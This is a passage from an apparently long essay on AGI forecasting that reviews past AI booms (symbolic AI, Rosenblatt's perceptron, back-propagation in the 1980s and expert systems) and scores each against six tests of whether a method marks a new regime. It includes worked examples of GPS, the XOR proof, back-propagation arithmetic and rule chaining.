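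The test also requires experts to expect AGI from the method, and here they disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll's definition required AI to reach the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Yet 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% considered current methods sufficient and 26% thought they might be. The sample is small, and the answers are hard to reconcile unless many respondents expect the breakthrough soon. In 2026, deep learning passes the test on when experts expect AGI, but only narrowly, if at all, on whether they expect it from this method.

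### Deep learning in 2016

An observer at the end of 2016 had a much thinner record to go on.

| Test | Verdict for 2016 | Main evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Pass | Lead in vision and speech, with translation following |
| Pace | Pass, field by field | ImageNet scores; no general measure |
| Returns to inputs | Fail | Larger networks did better, but by unpredictable amounts |
| Growth of inputs | Pass | Companies hiring researchers and designing special chips |
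| Paying use | Fail | Money mainly from other businesses and from donors |
| Expert expectation | Fail | Even odds of AGI only by about 2061 |

Deep learning in 2016 fails the test of returns to inputs because scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a larger model will improve, date from 2017 and later. It passes the test of growth of inputs fairly easily. Google had paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students formed after AlexNet, and in May 2016 it announced a chip it had designed for neural networks. But Google funded this work mostly from advertising, and OpenAI, then a year old, was a non-profit funded by donations.

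The verdict on the expectation test is based on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016 and published the next year. The 352 researchers who responded gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Deep learning therefore missed the test's 30-year limit. It would have met the date requirement if the limit had been 50 years, though the survey question did not mention deep learning.

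Someone who insisted on all six tests would therefore have refused, in 2016, to restart the count from 2012. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, refusing made little difference, because the chance of AGI within 20 years was 5.3% counting from Dartmouth and 6.2% counting from 2012. Restarting the count and also raising the first-trial probability to 1/50 would have given 27%. If deep learning does lead to AGI by 2036, tests strict enough to reject a false start will also have kept a cautious forecaster's estimate far too low for several years.

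### Were the tests chosen to fit?

These tests come mostly from deep learning's successes, so we should expect deep learning to do well on them. An admirer of expert systems in 1984 could have listed different tests, including whether a system can explain its conclusions in terms a specialist can check. Expert systems could do that by displaying the rules they had used, but deep networks still struggle with it.

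This objection is right about where the tests came from, so deep learning's passes prove little on their own. The earlier booms are a better test of the list. If expert systems in 1984 or symbolic AI in 1967 pass most of the tests on the evidence available at the time, the list cannot distinguish deep learning from a false start, however well deep learning scores. In the 2016 verdict, four years after AlexNet, deep learning failed three of the tests, which is some evidence that the list was not tailored to it.

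Some of the tests also have a justification that does not depend on deep learning. AGI can do virtually any cognitive task, so a method that works in only one field is a poor candidate for producing it. A higher yearly chance of AGI should normally show up as faster progress, more effort or better results from the same effort. Expert expectations and use by paying customers are less closely connected to AGI, and they are the tests most likely to have been included because deep learning now does well on them.

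A critic could fairly propose harder tests, such as learning from experience or doing open-ended work at the standard of a competent employee. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a complex board game in which AI still has difficulty learning from experience, and the models Hong tested fell short of the employee standard. Failing these tests would count heavily against a claim that AGI has arrived, but less against a claim of a new regime, which requires only that the yearly chance has risen.

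The earlier booms can show that a test is too easy. But nobody has built AGI, so no past case can confirm that a method which passes all six tests, or any other set, will lead to it.

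## Symbolic AI from 1956 to 1974

Symbolic AI began when the field did, so its supporters had no earlier failures to discount. An observer at the end of 1967 only had to estimate how likely the method was to produce AGI in any given year. The evidence was a few programs that did things only people had done before, and the forecasts of the people who wrote them.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

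Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist in the mid-1950s to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. It worked mostly backwards. To prove a statement B, it first looked for an axiom or proved theorem that would turn into B if one expression replaced another. If that failed, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and tried to prove A instead.

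*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes giving the program the first 52 theorems of one chapter in order. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each. With the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. It found no proof when the researchers removed those theorems. After they put back a single useful one, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes, about 90 times as long as the one-step proof had taken.

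The three men credited the program's success to heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps. The best exhaustive method they could devise would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. But as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) points out, the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes.

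Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), kept its problem-solving method, means-ends analysis, separate from the facts of any one subject. GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation could not be applied yet, GPS set a new goal of meeting the conditions for applying it.

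Suppose GPS has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

1. R is on the wrong side. For differences of order, the table lists a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". GPS applies it and gets "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The right-hand sides now match, but on the left GPS has an "if" where it wants an "or". Another rule rewrites "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
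3. Only the order of P and Q is wrong. The swapping rule also works on "or", and GPS reaches its goal.

The trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* ends with this third step. GPS also solved the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, and other puzzles about as hard. But a person had to supply the operations and the list of relevant differences for each new subject. In 1962 Newell wrote that most of the difficulties in organising such programs were "unsolved to some extent". GPS nevertheless set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*.

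### Checkers, calculus and analogies

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that played checkers (draughts). It searched moves and replies to a depth that depended on the position, then scored the resulting boards by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side. A later version, which beat a former Connecticut champion, learned by adjusting the weights when its score for a position differed from the score it got by looking further ahead. But Samuel had to choose the features himself, and the program never became good enough to beat the best players.

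The same approach did worse at chess, where a player has about 30 legal moves each turn, compared with about seven in checkers. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), James Slagle's SAINT program solved integration problems from first-year calculus. It checked whether a problem matched a standard form and, if not, used textbook techniques to break it into simpler problems. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY program answered intelligence-test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" It worked out how to change A into B, made similar changes to C, and chose the answer that fitted best. Both were impressive, but SAINT could only integrate, and ANALOGY needed a person to code the drawings as lines and curves.

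### Microworlds and SHRDLU

Over the next few years, MIT researchers concentrated on microworlds, simplified settings in which a program has few objects and actions to consider. A program could finish its search in a microworld, whereas a general-purpose program would run out of time and memory before it had examined enough actions to make a sensible choice.

The best-known result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. It simulated a table with coloured blocks and pyramids, and a robot arm to move them. If someone typed an instruction to put a pyramid on a red block, the program analysed the grammar and found objects in its model that fitted the description. It then ran a routine for the verb, which first cleared the top of the block if necessary. SHRDLU could also work out what "it" referred to, point out ambiguous questions and explain why it had done something.

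SHRDLU combined language, planning and memory in one program, so it looked like a first step, and extending it seemed to require only more words, objects and rules. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Newell and Simon had already concluded that a computer's symbols could represent features of the real world as well as numbers. If so, there was no obvious point at which the method would stop working.

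But Winograd had made the table simple enough that he could list everything that could matter on it. Nobody can make such a list for an ordinary conversation, so the microworld left out a large part of the problem. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that SHRDLU was never reliable even among its blocks.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that early success on a simple version of a task is a step towards the full task. He had seen it in machine translation, where researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries and thought a working translator was close, though they had solved only the easy problems. Early success can lead to more success, as AlexNet's did, but it is a mistake to assume that a method will keep working on harder problems without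 testing whether it does.

### What researchers predicted

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for many early forecasts while studying past predictions for Open Philanthropy. The table shows the main forecasts he found. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and codebreaker, and Marvin Minsky was one of the founders of AI research at MIT.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
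| 1957 | Simon | Machines will handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future" |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" in roughly 13 to 30 years |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978 |
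| 1965 | Good | A machine far more intelligent than any person will probably exist by 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | The same kind of machine as in 1965, around 1994, give or take ten years |

Simon made his 1957 forecast in a banquet speech on 14 November, which he and Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He also predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. The chess and theorem predictions had clearly failed by the deadline in November 1967, but the other two are harder to judge.

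People often quote Simon's 1960 forecast as a prediction of AGI. Muehlhauser doubts that it was one, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. That only partly supports the doubt, since people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines can also do. Simon's caveat limits which jobs he expected employers to automate more than what he expected machines to be able to do. The forecast may still fall short of AGI in Davidson's sense, because Simon did not say that the machines would cost no more than people. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* quotes a blunter remark from the same year, in which Simon expected machines to be capable of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

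Muehlhauser has a stronger case against another famous quotation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and described a Stanford robot called Shakey as almost ready to explore the Moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had privately expected AI to take anywhere from four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. Even without the *Life* quotation, Minsky's published 1967 forecast was very optimistic.

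No survey from 1967 shows how widely other researchers shared these views. The earliest one Muehlhauser found is from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when machines would reach adult human-level intelligence. Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, published the results in 1973. Of the respondents, 27% expected such machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. If the middle group's estimates were spread evenly over those 30 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. So the typical researcher was much less optimistic than Simon, at least by 1972.

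### Dreyfus and his critics

The RAND Corporation, the research institute where Newell and Simon had done much of their work, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate that work. His 1965 report found that research on game playing, problem solving and translation had quickly succeeded on simple tasks and then stalled. Pattern recognition, which he thought the other three depended on, had proved difficult from the start. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. Researchers defended such work as progress towards the final goal, but Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the Moon.

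He thought people avoided these difficulties by using abilities that the programs lacked. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking each piece, because the whole board draws attention to it. Someone solving a problem sees which features are essential. People also understand words only as precisely as the situation requires, whereas a program needs exact definitions from the start. His evidence that programs lacked the second ability came from the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon. To help a program plan its proofs in logic, they had sorted its 12 rules into eight essential and four inessential ones, so the program did not have to discover which rules mattered.

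Dreyfus concluded that digital computers were near their limits and that further progress on language and everyday problems would need a different kind of machine. This went well beyond his evidence, since programs can fail for many reasons other than the type of computer they run on.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, attacked the report in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). "There is no stagnation," he wrote. He argued that Dreyfus relied on old papers and mistook patient work on specific technical problems for a lack of results. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Soon afterwards, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program beat him easily. Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if existing machines were too weak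 for a task, Papert argued, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed.

Papert was right about chess and right that Dreyfus had not shown where the limits of digital computers lay. His reply was weaker on translation and ordinary language, where he had no comparable success to cite. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judges that neural networks now outperform people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, and those networks run on digital computers. Dreyfus's claim about digital computers has therefore fared badly, though his claim about the symbolic programs of the 1960s has held up much better. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often meant those programs when he wrote loosely of "digital computers".

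Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus convincing at the time, but he admits that he reads the report knowing what happened next. He might also have ignored Dreyfus, a philosopher whom most AI researchers dismissed. He thinks he could have been carried away by the optimism if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have shared the doubts of Claude Shannon and John Pierce.

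Well-informed people could resist the optimism about AI even before Dreyfus wrote his report. Shannon and Pierce expressed their doubts publicly in 1961, which is better evidence than any guess in hindsight about what a reader would have thought. Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single part had an easily described function. Pierce directed research at Bell Labs and admitted that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told him that his picture of the field was "almost completely false", and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it.

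### The verdict for 1967

| Test | Verdict for 1967 | Main evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Fail | Demonstrations in many fields, but little displacement of older methods |
| Pace | Fail | Simon's chess and theorem predictions missed; late progress in chess |
| Returns to inputs | Fail | Proofs slowed sharply as they got longer; translation stalled despite heavy spending |
| Growth of inputs | Pass | Generous Pentagon funding for new laboratories |
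| Paying use | Fail | Money mainly from government, with no clear commercial product |
| Expert expectation | Narrow pass | Simon, Minsky and Good optimistic; Shannon and Pierce doubtful |

Breadth is the hardest criterion to judge. Within about ten years, symbolic programs had dealt with logic, checkers, calculus and intelligence-test questions, a range that could reasonably be called broad. But the test is whether a method overtakes older ones, and most of these fields had no earlier program to overtake. In logic, Wang's specialised program easily beat the Logic Theorist, whose methods were supposed to be general. Deep learning in 2016, by contrast, was replacing established techniques.

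Greenblatt's program is the best argument that symbolic AI passes on pace. With it, computer chess went from losing to a child to respectable tournament play in seven years. But success in one game is not enough, because machine translation had made so little progress that an official review led the American government to stop funding it in 1966. Papert's point about larger computers was a reason to hope for better returns, but nobody in 1967 could show how much a larger machine would help.

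Evidence from the next seven years would not have changed these verdicts. SHRDLU was another demonstration, and the date Good expected was 16 years later in his 1970 forecast than in his 1962 one. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers still roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, so fast growth in the number of researchers is poor evidence that a method is working.

The boom did better on expert expectation than on any other measure except growth of inputs, but that result depends on giving more weight to the field's leaders than to its doubters. The 1972 survey's median of about 42 years would have missed the 30-year limit, as did the 2016 survey of deep learning, with a median of 45 years. The two surveys used different questions, but they do not suggest that experts had become more hopeful about AGI by 2016.

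An observer who trusted the field's leaders might have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 20 years of Dartmouth, which means a first-trial probability of 1/21 in Davidson's formula. After 11 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the 20 years from the end of 1967 would still have been 39%. With Davidson's central value of 1/300 instead, it would have been 6%.

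## The neural-network booms of 1958 and 1986

Neural networks disappointed their supporters twice before they succeeded. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron made headlines in 1958, but most researchers had given up on it by 1970. Interest returned in 1986 and faded again during the 1990s. Deep learning grew out of both episodes, so they are harder to judge than the other false starts.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

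In the Mark I Perceptron, fixed wiring connected 400 light sensors to a middle group of "association units". These units drove eight outputs through a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which were the only part of the machine that changed during training.

They followed the same rule that sorted the two-square cards, which adds the inputs to the weights after a wrong "no" and subtracts them after a wrong "yes".

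The perceptron convergence theorem shows that the corrections eventually stop if some set of weights would classify every example correctly, even though a correction for one example can spoil the answer to another. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives the standard proof. We can picture the weights as an arrow and a perfect set of weights as another arrow, of length 1. R is the length of the longest input, and γ is the margin, the distance from the perfect boundary to the nearest example.

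Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the perfect direction, so T corrections move them at least Tγ. But corrections happen only when the unit is wrong, which keeps the total length of the weights to at most R√T. An arrow cannot reach further in any direction than its own length, so Tγ is at most R√T, and therefore:

**T ≤ (R/γ)²**

If R is ten times the margin, the unit makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees.

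The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the perceptron project, presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. Rosenblatt had not yet built the Mark I, so he simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer. The simulation correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view for 97 of 100 squares. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

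The demonstration showed very little of this. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the perceptron judged images by how much they overlapped on its sensors. It could tell left from right but could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions.

Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and insisted that the perceptron was above all a model of the brain. But he was partly to blame for their coverage, because he had announced in his laboratory's magazine that a machine would soon identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

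### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky had been at school with Rosenblatt and argued with him at conferences. He told an interviewer that he had not believed the convergence claim at first. When it turned out to be correct, he began to worry about what the machine could not do. He and Seymour Papert published their answer, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

The best-known example is exclusive-or (XOR), which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It is the same problem as the cards with exactly one dark square. Suppose a single unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and adds a constant b to every sum. To get all four cases right, it needs:

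- neither input on, answer no: b < 0
- only the first on, answer yes: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on, answer yes: w₂ + b > 0
- both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, subtracting b once makes the total larger, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, which contradicts the last line. A single unit can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

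Rosenblatt's machine could compute XOR, because an association unit wired to both inputs can detect when both are on. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many sensors an association unit must be connected to as the image gets larger. Testing whether the number of dark points is odd or even requires at least one unit connected to every sensor. For testing whether the dark points form a single connected figure, the number of sensors required per unit also grows without limit, and reaches many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100. With that many connections per unit, a perceptron no longer works by combining small, local observations, which was its main attraction.

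For units that each see only a small area, the proof about connected figures uses the same argument as XOR. Minsky and Papert drew four figures that differ only at their two ends, which are too far apart for any one unit to see both. The first figure is in separate pieces, so the sum must be below zero. Changing either end alone connects the figure, so each change must lift the sum above zero. Making both changes lifts the sum further, but the figure is then in pieces again, and the perceptron wrongly classifies it as connected. An ordinary computer program can do the task by marking one dark point, then its dark neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and checking whether any dark point remains unmarked.

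David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. That is a fair defence of a brain model, but a weaker defence of a machine that is supposed to be useful. People can also at least count the dots if they have to.

None of the proofs covered networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Rosenblatt's 1961 book already had chapters on networks with four layers and a section on "back-propagating error correction". Block complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a temporary handhold for the final structure. But he had no reliable way to train the larger networks, and he conceded that no existing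 perceptron could begin to compete with a mouse.

### How researchers used the book

The dates in Olazaran's account do not fit well with the popular history in which *Perceptrons* killed neural-network research. Papert mocked that history in an essay by retelling it as *Snow White*, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman (The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* reproduces the passage). Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing for antennas and telephones some years before the book appeared. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and turned to symbolic robotics. According to Marvin Denicoff of ONR, Rosenblatt had failed to win larger grants well before 1969. ONR typically gave $40,000 or $50,000, and the Pentagon's research agency, which could give millions, had chosen symbolic AI.

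The book's main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they may have contributed to this decline before the book was published. Minsky and Papert also wanted to influence funding. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers were seeking money for bigger machines although they "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the work. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the book came to be read as grounds for abandoning the whole approach because symbolic AI was becoming the field's established method. Rosenblatt could do little to challenge this reading. He worked until his last years on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, and died in a boating accident in 1971.

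Olazaran goes further, arguing that neither side's case was intrinsically stronger. That is right about multilayer networks, where both sides were guessing, but less convincing about the single-layer machine, whose limits Minsky and Papert had proved. A funder in 1965 also had a reason for doubt unrelated to rivalry, since after seven years of work researchers still had no good way to train the networks that Rosenblatt's supporters cared about most. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

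### Back-propagation

To train a middle layer, a program has to calculate how each of the layer's weights affects the final error. Rosenblatt's units made this difficult because their output switched abruptly between yes and no. A small change to a weight usually left the output the same, so it didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum increases. The slope of that curve shows how much a small change in the sum will affect the output.

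One example is a chain with one input, one middle unit and one output unit. The input is 1, the weight into the middle unit is 0, and the weight from the middle unit to the output unit is 1. The middle unit's sum is 0, which the usual smooth curve converts to an output of 0.5. The output unit receives 0.5 and produces 0.62. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.38.

1. Multiply the error by the slope of the output unit's curve, 0.235. The result is 0.089.
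2. For the second weight, multiply this by the middle unit's output, 0.5. Raising that weight slightly reduces the error measure at a rate of 0.044.
3. For the first weight, pass the 0.089 back through the connecting weight, 1, and multiply by the slope of the middle unit's curve, 0.25, and by the input, 1. The rate is 0.022.

The program raises both weights a little, the second twice as much as the first, and goes on to the next example. With more layers, it repeats the last step for each layer. Understanding AI notes that Hinton and his colleagues were not the first to have this idea. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, back-propagation was not guaranteed to find the right weights when they existed.

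### The boom of the late 1980s

The demonstrations that followed were much more varied than Rosenblatt's with squares. NETtalk, by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, learned to pronounce written English from examples, a job that usually took a long list of hand-written rules. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a van along a road after training on pictures paired with the correct steering direction. Researchers at Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits on examples from the US Postal Service.

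People joined the field quickly. Olazaran cites a count by two MIT researchers in which the number of people working on neural networks grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A meeting in Utah in April 1986 had 160 participants, and a conference in San Diego the following year had 1,500.

DARPA then asked a group under Widrow to assess the technology. The study ran from October 1987 to February 1988 and led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored it, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, partly to compare neural networks with established methods on the same problems.

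Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble. Its supporters believed that large networks would do well on large problems, even though small networks had achieved only modest results. "The theory of neural nets is not good enough to support that statement," he said. The supporters' belief has since proved largely correct, but Fields was right that nobody could show it in 1988.

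### Why interest faded

The digit readers became a commercial success. *Between the Booms* reports that NCR built the Bell Labs technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996. By one account, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But networks did poorly on larger and more complex images.

Part of the trouble was the calculation that had made the method work. Each step back through the network multiplies the error signal by a weight and a slope, and the slope of the usual curve is never more than 1/4. If the weights are about 1, a signal that travels back through nine layers shrinks to at most:

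**(1/4)⁹ = 1/262,144**

The earliest layers then hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, known as the vanishing gradient, in 1991. Larger weights do not reliably cure it, because they can make the signal explode instead or push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. Vanishing gradients made deep networks hard but not impossible to train, since LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers.

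Researchers also had too few examples, though the learning theory of the period overstated how many they needed. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar calculate that, under that theory, a network with 10,000 weights needed about 32 million labelled examples to guarantee that its results would hold up on new cases, far more than anyone had. By the same calculation AlexNet would have needed about 190 billion, but 1.4 million images were enough to train it. Even that many labelled photographs would have been hugely expensive to collect in the early 1990s, and no chip then could have trained a network of AlexNet's size on them.

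Support vector machines, an alternative to neural networks, separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. A mathematical device called a kernel lets them draw curved boundaries. Their training problem has a single best solution, which a program can find reliably. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that no fast method can always tell whether suitable weights exist for a neural network with just two middle units and one output, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This result concerns the worst case and does not mean typical networks are hard to train. But a researcher in 1995 with a small dataset and a slow computer had good reasons to choose a support vector machine.

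Neural networks did not disappear as they nearly had in the 1970s. The standard AI textbook of 1995 gave them one of its 27 chapters. But Understanding AI's history describes a Princeton AI course in the autumn of 2008 that left its writer with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

### Training computation from 1958 to GPT-4

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's estimates for older systems are rough, but the differences between systems are so large that errors of a few-fold hardly matter.

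| Network | Year | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron | 1958 | just under 10⁶ |
| NETtalk | 1987 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ |

AlexNet used about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than the perceptron, and about seven more than NETtalk. GPT-4 used seven to eight orders of magnitude more than AlexNet. Network size accounts for about five of the 12 orders of magnitude between the perceptron and AlexNet, which had about 100,000 times as many adjustable weights as the Mark I. The other seven came from training on more examples, going through them many times, and using each weight at many places in the image.

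Davidson's count based on computing power starts at two weeks of a brain's computation, or roughly 10²¹ operations. NETtalk fell short of that by at least ten orders of magnitude, and even AlexNet fell short by more than three.

### Missing inputs or missing ideas?

One explanation for the long delay is that neural networks were the right method all along and lacked only data and computing power. The best evidence is that AlexNet closely resembles LeCun's much smaller networks of the 1990s. On this view, a laboratory with modern chips and millions of labelled photographs could have started the present boom around 1990.

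This explanation does not work for the perceptron. A single layer of adjustable weights cannot solve XOR from its two inputs, however much computing power is available. Rosenblatt's researchers had no good way to train more layers, so they needed a new training method as well as larger machines.

New ideas also mattered after 1986. AlexNet used units whose slope is 1 whenever they are active, so the error signal no longer shrank fourfold or more at every layer. In 2010 and 2015, researchers published better ways to choose the starting weights, which kept signals from dying out or exploding in deeper networks. Later work on translation produced attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Today's language models depend on it. Better inputs probably helped people find some of these ideas, because researchers learn more in a year when each experiment takes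 a day instead of a month.

The evidence best supports the view that the limits on neural networks changed over time. In 1958 the method was inadequate. By 1990 researchers had most of the methods they needed to recognise photographs, and the shortage of inputs was the larger obstacle. Getting from there to GPT-4 took both more computation and further ideas.

### The verdicts for 1962 and 1988

| Test | 1962 | 1988 | Main evidence at the time |
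|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Fail | Fail | Simple images in 1962; varied demonstrations in 1988, but little displacement of older methods |
| Pace | Fail | Fail | No steady gains on measures fixed in advance |
| Returns to inputs | Fail | Fail | No evidence from large networks; Fields's warning in 1988 |
| Growth of inputs | Pass | Pass | New projects and conferences in both booms; six times as many researchers by 1988 |
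| Paying use | Fail | Fail | Mostly public money; products still at an early stage |
| Expert expectation | Fail | Fail | Bold claims by supporters, but no broad expectation of AGI from the method |

An observer in 1962 had good reason to take the perceptron seriously as a new way for machines to learn. Rosenblatt had proved that learning would succeed on some problems, but his results gave little reason to expect AGI, and he openly discussed the single-layer machine's weaknesses. The sensible conclusion was that work on multilayer networks deserved continued funding and that the yearly chance of AGI had hardly changed.

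The choice was harder in 1988. Back-propagation had removed the main technical objection of 1969, so the perceptron's failure had become weak evidence against neural networks. That supported one of the two claims behind a restart. The other claim, that the yearly chance of AGI was now much higher, depended on large networks working far better than small ones, which nobody had yet shown. The 1988 verdict on breadth is the most debatable, because speech, driving and handwriting are very different tasks, and a hopeful observer could have expected neural networks to overtake older methods in all three within a few years.

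### Early methods and wrong methods

A method is wrong if more data and computing power would not have made it work. It is early if it later succeeds with more of both, perhaps after some improvements. Although both booms count as false starts, the single-layer perceptron was wrong as a general route to AI, while the multilayer networks of 1986 were early.

A forecaster who backs the right method too early can do as badly as one who backs the wrong method. Someone who restarted the count at the end of 1986 with a first-trial probability of 1/50 would have given AGI a 29% chance of arriving by the end of 2006. An equally confident supporter of a method with no future would have given the same figure. AlexNet did not appear until 2012, six years after that period ended. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the forecaster who restarted in 1986 will have counted 40 failures and will put the chance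 over the following 20 years at 18%, compared with 24% for someone who restarted in 2012.

The second forecaster can defend the higher figure by arguing that the networks of 1986 to 2012 were too small to be a fair test, and the difference of seven orders of magnitude strongly supports that. But AlexNet showed only that networks had become large enough to name objects in photographs, not how much computation AGI needs. If AGI needs many orders of magnitude more than developers use today, a restart in 2012 will also prove to have been too early.

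## Expert systems in the 1980s

In 1986, when back-propagation was drawing researchers to neural networks, most commercial money in AI was going into expert systems. Large companies relied on some of these programs every day, which had never happened with GPS or the perceptron. Observers in the 1980s therefore had much better evidence that expert systems were useful, but it was harder to tell whether a program that did one narrow job well made AGI any more likely.

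### Forward and backward chaining

An inference engine can work through its rules in either direction. Suppose a factory has a program for diagnosing faults in a steam cooker, with these three rules:

1. If the cooker is too cool and the boiler pressure is normal, then steam is not reaching the cooker.
2. If steam is not reaching the cooker and the valve switch is set to open, then the valve is stuck.
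3. If the valve is stuck, then an engineer should replace it.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. An operator enters the facts that the cooker is too cool, the pressure is normal and the switch is set to open. At first, only rule 1 matches. It adds that steam is not reaching the cooker, so rule 2 now matches, and rule 2's conclusion triggers rule 3.

Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion. To find out whether the valve needs replacing, the engine looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 3, which requires a stuck valve. Rule 2 could establish that the valve is stuck, but it depends on whether steam is reaching the cooker, which rule 1 determines. No rule determines temperature or pressure, so the program has to prompt the operator. If the pressure is low, rule 1 fails, and the program moves on to another fault without prompting the operator about the switch.

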